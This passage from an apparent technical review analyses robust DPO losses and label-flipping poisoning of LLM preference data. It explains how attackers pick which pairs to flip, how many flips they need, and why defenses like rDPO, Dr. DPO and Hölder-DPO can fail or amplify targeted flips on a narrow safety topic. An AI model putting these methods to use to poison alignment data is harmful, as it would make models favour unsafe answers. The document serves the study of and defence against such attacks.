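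All of this requires averaging over the whole dataset, while language models train on small batches. In a batch of one pair, wᵢ is 1 and Dr. DPO is the same as plain DPO. With batches of four, a flip rate of 40 percent, margins of 4 for correct pairs and −4 for flipped pairs, and τ = 1, the expected multiplier on a flipped pair is 0.105, compared with 0.030 for the full dataset. Most of the difference comes from the rare batches in which all four labels are wrong, because they contain no correct pairs for comparison.

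### Hölder-DPO changes the measure of mismatch

Fujisawa and colleagues start from the fact that DPO fits its predicted probabilities to the recorded labels by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions. The divergence uses the logarithm of the predicted probability, so the penalty grows without limit as the probability the model gives a recorded label approaches zero. A few implausible labels can therefore dominate the loss.

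Hölder-DPO replaces it with the density power divergence, one of a family of Hölder divergences, which uses a power of the probability instead. The loss for one pair is

−(1 + γ) σ(z)^γ + γ σ(z)^(1+γ)

where γ controls how strongly the loss discounts unlikely pairs. However wrong the model thinks a label is, the loss stays between −1 and 0. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that a flipped pair affects the learned model in proportion to σ(z)^γ σ(−z). That is plain DPO's weight times an extra factor σ(z)^γ, which falls to zero when the model strongly contradicts the label. Statisticians call a loss with this property redescending, because the influence of a data point rises and then comes back down as the point becomes more extreme.

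Differentiating the loss that the code uses gives a slightly different influence weight:

γ(1 + γ) σ(z)^γ σ(−z)²

In the theory, the second term of the divergence is an integral that doesn't depend on the dataset. It is impractical to compute, so the code replaces it with an average over the training pairs, which multiplies each pair's weight by another factor of σ(−z). The weight still falls to zero for pairs whose labels the model strongly contradicts, and it falls faster for pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

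At γ = 2, the default in the experiments, the loss is −3σ(z)² + 2σ(z)³. Substituting 1 − σ(z) for σ(−z) shows that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = −1 for every z. The default Hölder-DPO loss is therefore symmetric, so the argument about rescaling and shifting applies to it. At γ = 1 the loss is σ(−z)² − 1, a squared error that isn't symmetric, and training with it fits the recorded share of labels, as plain DPO does.

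The table compares the influence weights, with ε = 0.2 where a loss needs a flip rate and γ = 2 for Hölder-DPO:

| Margin | Plain DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO | Sigmoid loss | Hölder-DPO, in the theorem | Hölder-DPO, as trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 1.315 | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 1.214 | 0.232 | 0.105 | 0.013 | 0.066 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
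| 2 | 0.119 | 0.453 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.351 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.002 |

Only the relative sizes of the values within a column matter, since the learning rate can make up for a constant factor. Dr. DPO at τ = 1 matches the sigmoid column, except that it also divides by the dataset average.

### Whether Dr. DPO redescends

Fujisawa and colleagues list Dr. DPO among the losses that do not redescend and describe Hölder-DPO as the first that provably does. Yet Dr. DPO's multiplier wᵢ contains σ(zᵢ)^(1/τ), which goes to zero when the model assigns a very low probability to the pair's labeled preference.

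The disagreement is about the denominator of that multiplier. In the proof, the gradient of Dr. DPO divides by an average over the whole contaminated dataset, but the theorem it is meant to establish divides by an average over only the flipped pairs. If every pair in the average is flipped, the numerator and denominator shrink together and their ratio averages 1, which is how the appendix concludes that the influence approaches that of plain DPO.

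The gradient in the proof is the correct one. The clean pairs keep its denominator away from zero, so the influence of a flip vanishes as the flip becomes more implausible. A simpler derivation gives the same result. Every pair shares the denominator, so it drops out when the total gradient is zero, and each pair then has a weight proportional to σ(z)^(1/τ) σ(−z). This is the weight in the Hölder-DPO theorem with γ = 1/τ. By the Hölder-DPO paper's criterion, Dr. DPO on the full dataset redescends just as Hölder-DPO does.

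Their reading does apply to a batch that contains only flipped pairs. It also matters for their comparison, because they trained with batches of four pairs and accumulated gradients over eight batches. If the code averaged within each batch of four, the Dr. DPO baseline was weaker than the full-dataset version.

The other classifications are correct. Under rDPO, the influence of an extreme flip approaches (1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε), which is larger than the limit of 1 under plain DPO. Influence redescends under the sigmoid loss, which isn't on their list, and under FA-DPO for any flip rate between zero and one half.

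### The tail contamination assumption

A redescending loss discounts pairs that look implausible, so it helps only if the flipped pairs are among them. Fujisawa and colleagues state this as the tail contamination assumption, which requires the average of σ(z)^γ over the flipped pairs to be close to zero under the model that clean data would produce.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how clear the honest preferences are. If a pair has a margin of 4 under its clean label, its flipped version has σ(−4)² = 0.0003 at γ = 2, and the assumption holds. At a clean margin of 1 the value is 0.072, and for two equally good responses it is 0.25, which is too large to treat as zero. The loss also can't distinguish an honest minority label on a divisive question from a flip. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the majority opinion as the truth, and they advise against using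 it where minority views matter. An attacker can break the assumption by flipping pairs whose two responses get similar scores from the clean model.

The assumption matters most for another feature of Hölder-DPO, an estimate of how many labels in the dataset are wrong. If flipped pairs contribute almost nothing to the average of σ(z)^γ, the size of that average reveals the share of clean pairs. The estimate of this share is

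[average of σ(z)] × [average of σ(z)^γ] / [average of σ(z)^(1+γ)]

If a model gives probability 1 to every clean label and 0 to every flipped one, the formula returns the exact share of clean labels. The method then sorts the pairs by σ(z) and marks the lowest as mislabeled, up to the estimated number of flips.

Ambiguous pairs inflate the estimated share of flipped labels. Suppose no label is wrong, half of the pairs are toss-ups with σ(z) = 0.5, and the other half are clear with σ(z) = 0.98. At γ = 2, the formula gives a clean share of 84 percent, which implies that 16 percent of the labels are flipped.

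### Results on random flips

Nishimori and colleagues first tested symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten-digit images. They gave the higher digit the higher reward and generated the labels with the Bradley–Terry model. They then flipped some of the 10,000 training labels at random, trained a small image network for 100 epochs and measured how often it picked the higher digit in 1,000 new pairs. They repeated this with five random seeds.

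For the language-model test they fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's data and, separately, on 20,000 from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4. Training lasted one epoch. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's answers to 1,024 test prompts were more helpful than reference answers. The table gives accuracy for the digits and win rates for the language models, in percent:

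| Test | Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic (as in DPO) | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
| Digits | Sigmoid | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |
| Digits | Ramp | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Anthropic data | DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 |
| Anthropic data | Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Sigmoid | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

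The ramp loss is a symmetric loss that falls linearly between margins of −1 and 1 and is flat elsewhere. On the digits, the sigmoid and ramp losses beat the logistic loss by more than 10 points at both flip rates. A third symmetric loss, the unhinged loss 1 − z, matched the logistic loss at 20 percent and beat it by only 3 points at 40 percent. The logistic loss should still rank digits correctly given unlimited data, so it probably collapsed because the network memorized wrong labels over 100 epochs. Random flips don't move the minimizer of the sigmoid and ramp losses, but both also lost more than 20 points at the 40 percent rate because a finite sample contains less information when more of its labels are wrong.

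The effect is much smaller for the language models than for the digits. At a 40 percent flip rate, the sigmoid loss beat DPO by 2.5 points on Anthropic's data and 5.2 on UltraFeedback, but it was already 1.3 and 3.0 points ahead with no added flips, so only about 1 to 2 points of the gap come from resisting the added noise. This may be because the model trained for only one epoch and had less opportunity to memorize. The ten random seeds in this test varied only the generated answers, so they don't show how much the results would change between training runs.

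rDPO did about as well as DPO in this test, even though it had the true flip rate: 79.7 percent on Anthropic's data and 55.2 on UltraFeedback, with 40 percent of labels flipped. The appendix, however, prints its formula with a plus sign, which would make it rescaled label smoothing. This could be a misprint, since the formula printed for cDPO would train the model to prefer the worse responses when there are no flips, and cDPO plainly didn't do that. The row is weak evidence about rDPO either way.

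Fujisawa and colleagues first tested Hölder-DPO on writing positive film reviews. They generated continuations of review openings with GPT2-large, a small, older model, and used a sentiment classifier to pick the better continuation in each pair. They dropped pairs whose scores were close, which makes the tail assumption more likely to hold, and trained on 10,000 of the rest after flipping 10 to 40 percent of the labels. Over ten seeds, Hölder-DPO had a higher average reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at each flip rate.

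At a flip rate of 40 percent, the choice of γ had these effects:

| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Share of marked pairs that were really flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% |

Reward is lowest at γ = 1, where the loss learns the recorded share of labels, as plain DPO does. At the default of γ = 2, the method mistakes few correct labels for flipped ones, but it underestimates the flip rate and finds only about 55 percent of the flipped pairs. At γ = 6 it finds about 86 percent. A developer who doesn't know the true flip rate can't tell which setting is best.

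The largest models in these experiments had 8 and 12 billion parameters, and they trained on multilingual conversations with 40 percent of the labels flipped. A small GPT-4.1 model judged the answers against the preferred responses in the test data:

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

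Hölder-DPO gained about 5 points over DPO. Dr. DPO came second, as expected, since its loss also redescends, and the small batches may explain part of its gap to Hölder-DPO. rDPO didn't improve on DPO. Its correction multiplies the effect of each flip by 5 at this flip rate, and a dataset of 18,000 messages may have been too small for averaging to make up for that.

These tests all use random flips. Yang and colleagues have since compared existing robust losses with their own defenses under deliberate attacks.

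Fujisawa and colleagues also ran Hölder-DPO on Anthropic's data without adding any flips. It estimated that about 25 percent of the labels were wrong, close to the inconsistency rates in earlier reports. Removing the pairs it marked as mislabeled improved results with every loss they tried, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data.

Some of the removed labels may have been deliberate, though. In one pair, the user asks how to snort cocaine, both responses comply, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues count this as a flip because the other response is more helpful, but an annotator trying to limit harm would have chosen the same label.

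## How an attacker chooses which pairs to flip, and how many are needed

An attacker who can flip only a few labels has to choose which ones. For a log-linear policy trained with plain DPO, each possible flip corresponds to a vector of known length and direction, and the attacker needs a few vectors that add up to a given total.

### Each flip adds a fixed vector

Yang and colleagues proved that flipping a pair under plain DPO shifts its gradient by βv whatever the current model, where v is the features of the response labeled as preferred minus those of the other response. This holds because the pair's influence weights before and after the flip add up to 1. Under the sigmoid loss, for example, their sum varies with the margin, so the gradient shift is not fixed.

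Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular weights θ†. Let g† be the total gradient of the clean dataset at θ†, which measures how strongly the clean labels pull the model away from there. Training ends where the total gradient is zero, so the flips succeed if

g† + (sum of βv over the flipped pairs) = 0

This condition is sufficient because the loss, with its small quadratic penalty, has only one minimum. If the sum is off by ε, the trained weights are within ε/m of θ†, where m is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss.

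Writing out g† makes the condition easier to interpret. Without the penalty, β cancels and leaves

sum of v over the flipped pairs = sum of σ(−z†) v over all pairs

where z† is a pair's margin under the target model. The factor σ(−z†) is the probability that the target model gives to the opposite of the recorded label. The flips therefore have to match, feature by feature, the total disagreement between the target model and the clean labels.

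### A toy dataset with two features

In this example, 100 preference pairs each contain one response that praises a phone brand and one that criticizes it. The model uses only two features of a response, its formality and its amount of praise. The example sets β to 1 and the reference weights to zero, and leaves out the penalty.

| Kind of pair | Praising response minus critical one (formality, praise) | Pairs | Labels favoring the critical response |
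|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0, 1) | 60 | 30 |
| Formal praise | (1.2, 1.6) | 20 | 10 |
| Casual praise | (−1.2, 1.6) | 20 | 10 |

Honest labelers split evenly on every kind of pair, so DPO learns a weight of 0 for both features. The attacker wants a weight of 0.5 on praise and still 0 on formality. Such a model would favor the praising response 62 percent of the time in plain pairs and 69 percent of the time in the others. The flips have to make up the difference from an even split, which is

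60 × 0.122 × 1 + 40 × 0.190 × 1.6 = 19.5

units of praise. Only flips of labels that favor the critical response help. Their arrows are (0, −1) for plain pairs, (−1.2, −1.6) for formal praise and (1.2, −1.6) for casual praise, and the chosen arrows must add up to (0, −19.5).

Flipping 20 plain pairs gives (0, −20), and training on the result gives a praise weight of 0.51. Flipping six pairs with formal praise and six with casual praise gives (0, −19.2) and a weight of 0.49. The second choice has nearly the same effect with only 12 flips because its arrows are longer and their formality parts cancel. If the attacker flipped only the pairs with formal praise, the model would also learn to favor formal writing.

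### Hard to solve exactly, often easy to approximate

There are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose 12 pairs out of 100. With a single feature, the attacker must pick numbers from a list that add up to an exact total. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The problem with many features includes the single-feature problem as a special case, so it is at least as hard.

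An attacker rarely needs the exact total, though. In the toy example, a miss of 0.3 changed the learned weight by only about 0.01. Getting close enough also becomes easier as the dataset grows. If labels could flip by a fraction, finding the fewest flips would be a linear program, which software can solve quickly. If that program has a solution, it has an optimal one with no more fractional labels than there are features. Rounding each fractional label causes an error of at most half an arrow, or β. With d features, the total error is at most βd however many pairs the dataset holds, while the required total grows with the dataset.

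Yang and colleagues developed two search methods. One uses lattices (regular grids of points) to look for the smallest set of flips. The other is greedy and repeatedly picks the arrow that lines up best with what remains of the target. In the toy example, a greedy choice based on direction alone takes the plain pairs and succeeds with about 20 flips, which is more than necessary.

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on real data, using pairs from Stanford's Reddit-based dataset with features computed by DistilBERT, a small language model. They picked some pairs at random, defined the target as the sum of those pairs' arrows, and checked whether the methods could recover those pairs. With 7 planted flips among 50 pairs, both methods found all seven, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy method in about 0.14 milliseconds. The policy trained on the flipped labels was about 0.22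 away from the clean policy, measured by the total difference in response probabilities. In the tests against the planted target, the distance was about 0.012.

The greedy method has a guarantee only if the vectors point in sufficiently different directions. For ten flips with vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity between any two vectors in the dataset must be at most 1/19 (about 0.053) in absolute value. The highest similarity was 0.807 in a random subset of 401 real pairs and 0.263 in a subset selected for variety, so the guarantee covered only one flip in the random subset and two in the varied one. With ten planted flips, the greedy method still often came close to the target on the varied subset, but it chose more wrong pairs on the random one.

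These tests show less about real attacks than the success rates suggest. Every target was reachable by construction, so the tests don't show whether flips can produce a behavior an attacker would want. Also, DistilBERT's features have 768 dimensions. With only fifty vectors in that many dimensions, there is normally just one combination that adds up to a given total, and ordinary linear algebra can find it. But preference datasets for large models usually have many more pairs than features.

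### A lower bound on the number of flips

Under the usual scaling of features, a single flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least

‖g†‖ / (2β)

flips, where ‖g†‖ is the length of the target gradient. If the attacker tolerates a miss of ε, the bound is (‖g†‖ − ε) / (2β). In the toy example it gives 19.5/2, or at least 10 flips, compared with the 12 found above.

If the target is the clean model, g† is zero and so is the bound. For nearby targets, the bound grows roughly in proportion to their distance from the clean model. Doubling the wanted praise weight from 0.5 to 1 raises the required total from 19.5 to 35.1 and the minimum from 10 flips to 18. An attacker can reach the target with weight 1 using 23 flips, by reversing all 20 useful labels on the formal and casual pairs and 3 on plain ones. For very distant targets, the number of flips needed levels off because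 the attacker runs out of useful labels. Making the model favor praise without limit requires flipping all 50 labels that favor the critical response.

A low bound doesn't guarantee that an attack exists. If no pair in the dataset differed in some third feature, such as whether the response contains a link, no set of flips could change the weight on that feature.

Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller β weakens each flip, so more flips may be needed to cancel a fixed g†. But g† also depends on β, and without the penalty the two effects offset each other. An attacker in the toy example who wanted the same shift in preferences would still need 12 flips at β = 0.1.

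The size of the dataset matters because g† is a sum over pairs. If the toy dataset were copied 1,000 times, the same target would take about 12,000 flips out of 100,000 labels, which is still 12 percent. If the other 99,900 pairs instead differed only in formality, with evenly split labels, they would not oppose the praise target, and 12 flips, or 0.012 percent of the dataset, would still be enough. The number of flips needed therefore depends on how many clean pairs affect the wanted behavior. A target that affects a narrow topic can be close to the clean model, in the sense that it takes few flips to reach, even if the behavior on that topic changes completely.

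### Cheaper flips with the same effect

The toy attacker can get exactly the same model with 14 flips instead of 20. Twenty flips of plain pairs add up to (0, −20), and so do five flips of formal praise, five of casual praise and four of plain pairs.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, by Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, generalizes this. For an RLHF reward model with fixed features and a trainable last layer, they prove that two flip patterns train the same reward model if their feature-weighted sums are equal. This is the condition from the DPO analysis without the penalty. It sets one equation per feature, while the attacker can adjust one label per pair. With 160,800 pairs and 3,072 features, the pattern could change in more than 157,000 independent directions without affecting the reward model. Some of these changes usually lower the number of flips.

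The proof assumes that the attacker can set the probability of each label instead of the label itself, and that training finds the exact minimum. In practice, the method solves a linear program and rounds the result.

Kusaka and colleagues also derive a lower bound. Represent an attack as a list with a 1 for each flipped pair and a 0 for each other pair, and let p be the part of this list that the features can register (technically, its projection onto the space that the features span). The number of flips is then at least

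‖p‖² / max |pᵢ|

For the 20 flips in the toy example, this bound gives 12.5, so any attack with exactly the same effect needs at least 13 flips. Yang and colleagues' simpler bound gives 10.

Adding features can't reduce the number of flips needed to reach a given target, because each new feature adds an equation that the flips must satisfy. This suggests that models with more features resist flips better, at least while the features stay fixed. If training can also change the features, the attacker needs far fewer flips in the worst case, since they may have to satisfy only one equation. Kusaka and colleagues consider that case too pessimistic as a prediction, because training may not find the features that such an attack relies on.

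Their experiments started from *RLHFPoison* (2023), an attack that flips labels to make a model write longer answers. It flipped 5 percent of the labels in Anthropic's public data and in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. They then computed a pattern with fewer flips and trained three language models with DPO on the original labels and on each poisoned version. The table is ordered by the number of pairs per feature, and the last two columns give the average increase in answer length over the model trained on the original labels.

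| Dataset | Model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Longer answers, original attack | Longer answers, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| Anthropic data | Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| Anthropic data | Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
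| Anthropic data | Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The reduction in flips grows with the number of pairs per feature, as the theory predicts. On Anthropic's data, the attack needed 5,600 to 6,400 flips, down from about 8,000. The number of flips did not fall on a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features. On synthetic data, it began to fall at about five pairs per feature.

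The attack with fewer flips was also weaker on Anthropic's data. For Phi-3.5-mini, the number of flips fell by 30 percent but the effect fell by half, so each remaining flip contributed less. The measurements for the two Llama models are too noisy to show whether the effect fell for them. Rounding may explain part of the loss, because the linear program can leave up to 3,072 labels fractional for Phi-3.5-mini, more than half the number of remaining flips. A stricter test of the reduction would be to run *RLHFPoison* itself with the smaller number of flips.

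### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

For DPO with a log-linear policy, Nika and colleagues construct an attack in which the number of added pairs grows linearly with the size of the clean dataset. It also grows with the distance between the target and the model that clean data would produce.

Yang and colleagues say this result shows that the attacker needs a number of pairs that grows linearly, but the theorem only proves that such a number is enough. The lower bound is much weaker. Without clean data, it is proportional to the squared distance between the target weights and the reference weights. With clean data, the bound is lower by the number of clean pairs. For 100,000 clean pairs and a penalty strength of 1, it doesn't require any added pairs unless that distance exceeds about 167.

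If the clean labels oppose the target, the number of pairs an attacker must add grows linearly with the size of the clean dataset. The clean data's pull away from the target can be measured as the gradient along the line from the reference weights to the target, times the distance between them. An added pair whose margin under the target is t cancels an amount t / (1 + e^t) of this pull, which is never more than 0.278. Doubling the clean dataset doubles the pull, so the attacker has to add twice as many pairs.

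In the toy example, an attacker needs 12 flips but about 36 added pairs, even if the responses in every added pair differ only in praise and by the largest possible amount. An added pair has an influence weight below one half because the target model already favors the response that the pair labels as preferred, while a flip changes the gradient by the full βv. Flipping a pair therefore changes the gradient more than twice as much as adding a copy of it with the label reversed, as long as the target model agrees with the reversed label.

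The findings on flips and on added pairs are compatible. For a fixed target and a growing supply of clean pairs that oppose it, both kinds of attack need a constant share of the data. Kusaka and colleagues reduce that share, but the number of pairs needed still grows linearly with the dataset. The attackers differ mainly in what they can reach. Nika and colleagues' attacker can produce any difference in features, so any log-linear policy is a possible target. An attacker who flips labels can only reverse the feature differences already in the dataset, each of them once.

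Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison than RLHF as the target moves away from the reference model. The comparison relies on the weak lower bound, so it is informative only for small datasets or very distant targets.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs the features of every response to compute the arrows, and all the clean labels, the reference model, β and the penalty to compute g†. The attacker also has to express the desired behavior as a set of weights. Kusaka and colleagues assume that the attacker has the labeled dataset and knows the exact structure of the reward model.

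Ordinary annotators have almost none of this information. They see the pairs assigned to them, but not other people's labels or the model's internal features. They would know more if the developer used a public dataset and started from a model with downloadable weights, since anyone can compute such a model's features. Even then, the arrows shift once DPO trains the earlier layers. Yang and colleagues show that meeting the condition at θ† then means training could stop there, but not that it will. An attack may still work despite this shift. In the experiments with longer answers, Kusaka and colleagues used the starting model's features to compute the patterns that needed fewer flips, then trained the whole network, and the answers still became longer.

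The malicious training platform in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* runs the training, so it would have all the information needed to choose pairs by their geometry. But it has little need to do so, since it can reverse every label on a topic or tamper with training in other ways.

Attacks can also work with less information. *RLHFPoison* chooses its flips with a reward model trained on clean labels. *SAFER* (2025) cites Wu and colleagues, who manipulated models by flipping 0.3 percent of preference labels. Some of their methods use gradients, while others rank pairs by distance, which should require less knowledge of the model under attack.

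In the toy example, an attacker who can read the responses but knows nothing about the features could flip labels at random among those that favor the critical response. Each flip adds 1.24 units of praise on average, and the formality parts roughly cancel. About 16 flips would be enough, compared with 12 for an attacker who knows everything. The gap could be wider in a model with thousands of features, where an attacker can't easily tell from the text which flips have side effects.

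## Why protection against random flips fails when the flips are chosen

An adversary can keep the overall flip rate very low and still decide most of the labels on one subject. Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 preference pairs, and 200 of them concern the same risky household task. Each of those 200 has one response that gives the safe answer and one that does not. Honest labelers preferred the safe answer in 180 pairs and the other in 20. Assume for now that the model can learn this subject separately from everything else, and let z be the margin of the safe answer over the other, regardless of which one the label favors. Plain DPO then settles at the log-odds of the labels, z = log(180/20) = 2.20, which means a 90 percent preference for the safe answer.

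If 100 labels, or 1 percent of the dataset, are flipped at random, about two of them are on this subject, and the average count becomes 178.4 to 21.6. The log-odds fall to 2.11, a change nobody would notice. The probability that random flips give the unsafe answer a majority is below one in 10¹⁰⁰.

An adversary can instead use all 100 flips on labels that favor the safe answer. The count becomes 80 safe to 120 unsafe and the log-odds −0.41, so the model now assigns a 60 percent probability to the unsafe answer being preferred. The flip rate is still 1 percent overall, but it is 50 percent among these 200 comparisons.

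The table gives the margin each loss reaches on this subject as the adversary flips more of the safe labels. Where the table gives no limit, the loss keeps falling as the margin moves in that direction, so the margin keeps moving until training stops.

| Chosen flips | Labels, safe to unsafe | Plain DPO | rDPO, assumed rate 0.3 | Dr. DPO, τ = 2 | Sigmoid loss, and Hölder-DPO at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
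| 0 | 180 to 20 | 2.20 | no upper limit | 4.39 | no upper limit |
| 60 | 120 to 80 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.81 | no upper limit |
| 79 | 101 to 99 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | no upper limit |
| 80 | 100 to 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | any value |
| 81 | 99 to 101 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.04 | no lower limit |
| 100 | 80 to 120 | −0.41 | −1.10 | −0.81 | no lower limit |

The learned ranking reverses at 80 flips under every loss. For plain DPO and the common symmetric losses, this follows from a theorem that Nishimori and colleagues use to defend symmetric losses. They prove that the minimizer of any loss in a broad class ranks two responses as the majority of labels does. The model therefore learns the honest labels' ranking if random flips leave the majority intact, but learns the adversary's ranking if chosen flips reverse the majority. Their guarantee for noisy labels accordingly requires flip rates that are below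 one half and don't depend on the pair.

### How rDPO amplifies a flip

rDPO adds a constant to every pair's influence weight, so its loss is the plain DPO loss minus e / (1 − 2e) times the pair's margin, where e is the assumed flip rate. A flip reverses this constant pull along with the usual one, which multiplies its effect on the gradient by 1 / (1 − 2e), or 2.5 at e = 0.3.

rDPO's correction enlarges the lead of whichever response the recorded labels favor. This restores leads that random flips have shrunk, but it also enlarges a lead that an adversary has created by choosing which labels to flip. If a share p of the recorded labels favors a response and rDPO assumes a flip rate e, it learns the share (p − e) / (1 − 2e). When e is 0.3 and chosen flips have pushed the recorded share down to 0.40, rDPO learns 0.25. An adversary needs 100 flips to reach 0.25 against rDPO, compared with 130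 against plain DPO.

rDPO reduces the number of flips an attacker needs by more when honest opinion is evenly split. In the earlier toy dataset about a phone brand, an attacker needed 12 flips to make a model trained with plain DPO moderately favor praise. With rDPO at e = 0.3, each flip counts 2.5 times while the honest labels still cancel out, so about five flips are enough.

Yang and colleagues assumed a flip rate of 0.3 in their comparison of losses because their attacks flipped 30 percent of the labels. A developer might find that rate strange when only 1 percent of the labels are wrong. With e = 0.01, however, rDPO only changes a recorded share from 0.400 to 0.398, which does no extra harm but repairs nothing.

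Knowing the local flip rate wouldn't help much. Suppose the adversary flips 70 of the 180 safe labels, so that the local rate is 35 percent and the recorded share is 0.55. With e = 0.35, the formula returns 0.67, well short of the true 0.90, because it assumes that flips hit both kinds of label at the same rate, and this adversary flips only safe labels. To correct a recorded share of 0.40 to 0.90, the developer would have to set e to 0.625, which is above the limit of one half and would reverse the learned preference on every subject whose labels are clean.

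Label smoothing errs in the opposite direction. At a rate of 0.3, it moves the poisoned share from 0.40 to 0.46 and the clean share from 0.90 to 0.66, so it limits the adversary's gain only by reducing confidence in all labels.

### Losses that follow the majority

The margin that minimizes the sigmoid loss depends only on which answer has the majority of labels. With 79 chosen flips, the safe answer still has 101 of the 200 labels, so the minimizer is the same as with clean labels. With 81 flips, the safe answer loses its majority and the minimizer moves to the opposite extreme. Between 79 and 81 flips, the margin under plain DPO only moves from 0.02 to −0.02.

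Limited training makes the jump less sharp, because a narrow lead moves the margin slowly. If a run of small training steps brings the margin to 4 on clean labels, the same run brings it to only 0.2 after 79 flips. After 100 flips, the margin reaches −2.4, compared with −0.41 under plain DPO. Flips below the threshold therefore slow learning, and flips above it do more damage than they would under plain DPO.

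Hölder-DPO might seem to escape this, since Fujisawa and colleagues designed it to ignore implausible labels even when many are wrong. But their training objective is symmetric at its default setting of γ = 2, so it has the same threshold. Let s be the probability that the model gives the safe answer. With 80 labels for that answer and 120 against it, the average loss is

0.6s² − 0.4s³ − 0.6

This expression rises steadily from −0.6 at s = 0 to −0.4 at s = 1, so it is lowest for a model that never prefers the safe answer, as with the sigmoid loss.

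The threshold comes from the shortcut in the code, which averages the second term of the divergence over the recorded labels only. If the term instead covered both possible labels of each pair, the slope of the average loss would be proportional to

(s − p) [s^(γ−1) + (1 − s)^(γ−1)]

and the minimum would lie at s = p, the recorded share of labels for the safe answer, for every γ. The exact version would then learn 0.40 on the poisoned subject, the same as plain DPO. Neither version recovers 0.90.

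A threshold is most dangerous where honest labelers are almost evenly split. Suppose the 200 pairs compared two phone brands, and honest labelers favored one by 104 to 96. Flipping five chosen labels, 0.05 percent of the dataset, changes the split to 99 to 101. Plain DPO moves only slightly, from 0.08 to −0.02. The sigmoid loss switches from favoring one brand as strongly as training allows to favoring the other just as strongly.

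### Discounting pairs by their margin

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced Dr. DPO in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. The method discounts pairs by their margin, partly to avoid estimating a flip rate. They describe low values of its temperature τ, such as 0.5, as conservative settings that reduce the effect of possibly noisy pairs, and higher values, such as 2, as risk-tolerant. For their tests, they created wrong rankings by swapping the two responses in randomly chosen pairs.

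A discount based on the margin can't separate honest labels from flipped ones where the model is undecided. Every pair starts training at a margin of zero, where it has the same weight as its flipped version. On the poisoned subject, 120 labels favor the unsafe answer and 80 favor the safe one. Each label pulls with equal strength, so the first step goes toward the unsafe answer under all of these losses.

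The discount then starts to work for the adversary. Suppose training has taken the safe answer's margin to −1. The honest labels for the safe answer now contradict the model, and the flipped labels agree with it:

| Loss | Weight of an honest label for the safe answer | Weight of a flipped label | Flipped relative to honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.37 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.197 | 0.197 | 1 |
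| Dr. DPO, τ = 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.144 | 2.7 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 4 | 0.056 | 0.413 | 7.4 |

The Dr. DPO row omits a divisor that all pairs share. Under plain DPO, the gradient from correct labels grows as the model moves away from them, which stops the margin at −0.41. For the same reason, a random wrong label has a gradient 55 times as large as a correct one on a pair the model has learned well. The sigmoid loss removes this corrective effect, and the steeper discounts reverse it by giving more weight to labels that agree with the model's current preference.

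With Dr. DPO at τ = 0.5, a model at a margin of −1 keeps moving away from the safe answer unless more than 73 percent of the labels on the subject are honest. Yang and colleagues similarly explain that as the model fits the attacked labels, the honest comparisons that oppose them become harder to fit, so a loss that discounts hard comparisons may leave the poison in place.

Evidence on classifiers suggests that discarding implausible examples is an unreliable defense against targeted poisoning. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes attacks that add mislabeled examples to one group within a dataset, and tests several defenses, including TRIM, which fits a model to the examples with the lowest loss. For a classifier trained on photographs of faces, with twice as many poisoned examples as the group had members, TRIM reduced the drop in accuracy for one group from 48 points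 to zero. For another group, accuracy fell 24 points without TRIM and 26 with it.

### The tail assumption and the cleaning step

Hölder-DPO assumes that a clean model would assign very low probability to the flipped pairs (tail contamination). This assumption fails where honest opinion is closely divided, as it is on the two phone brands.

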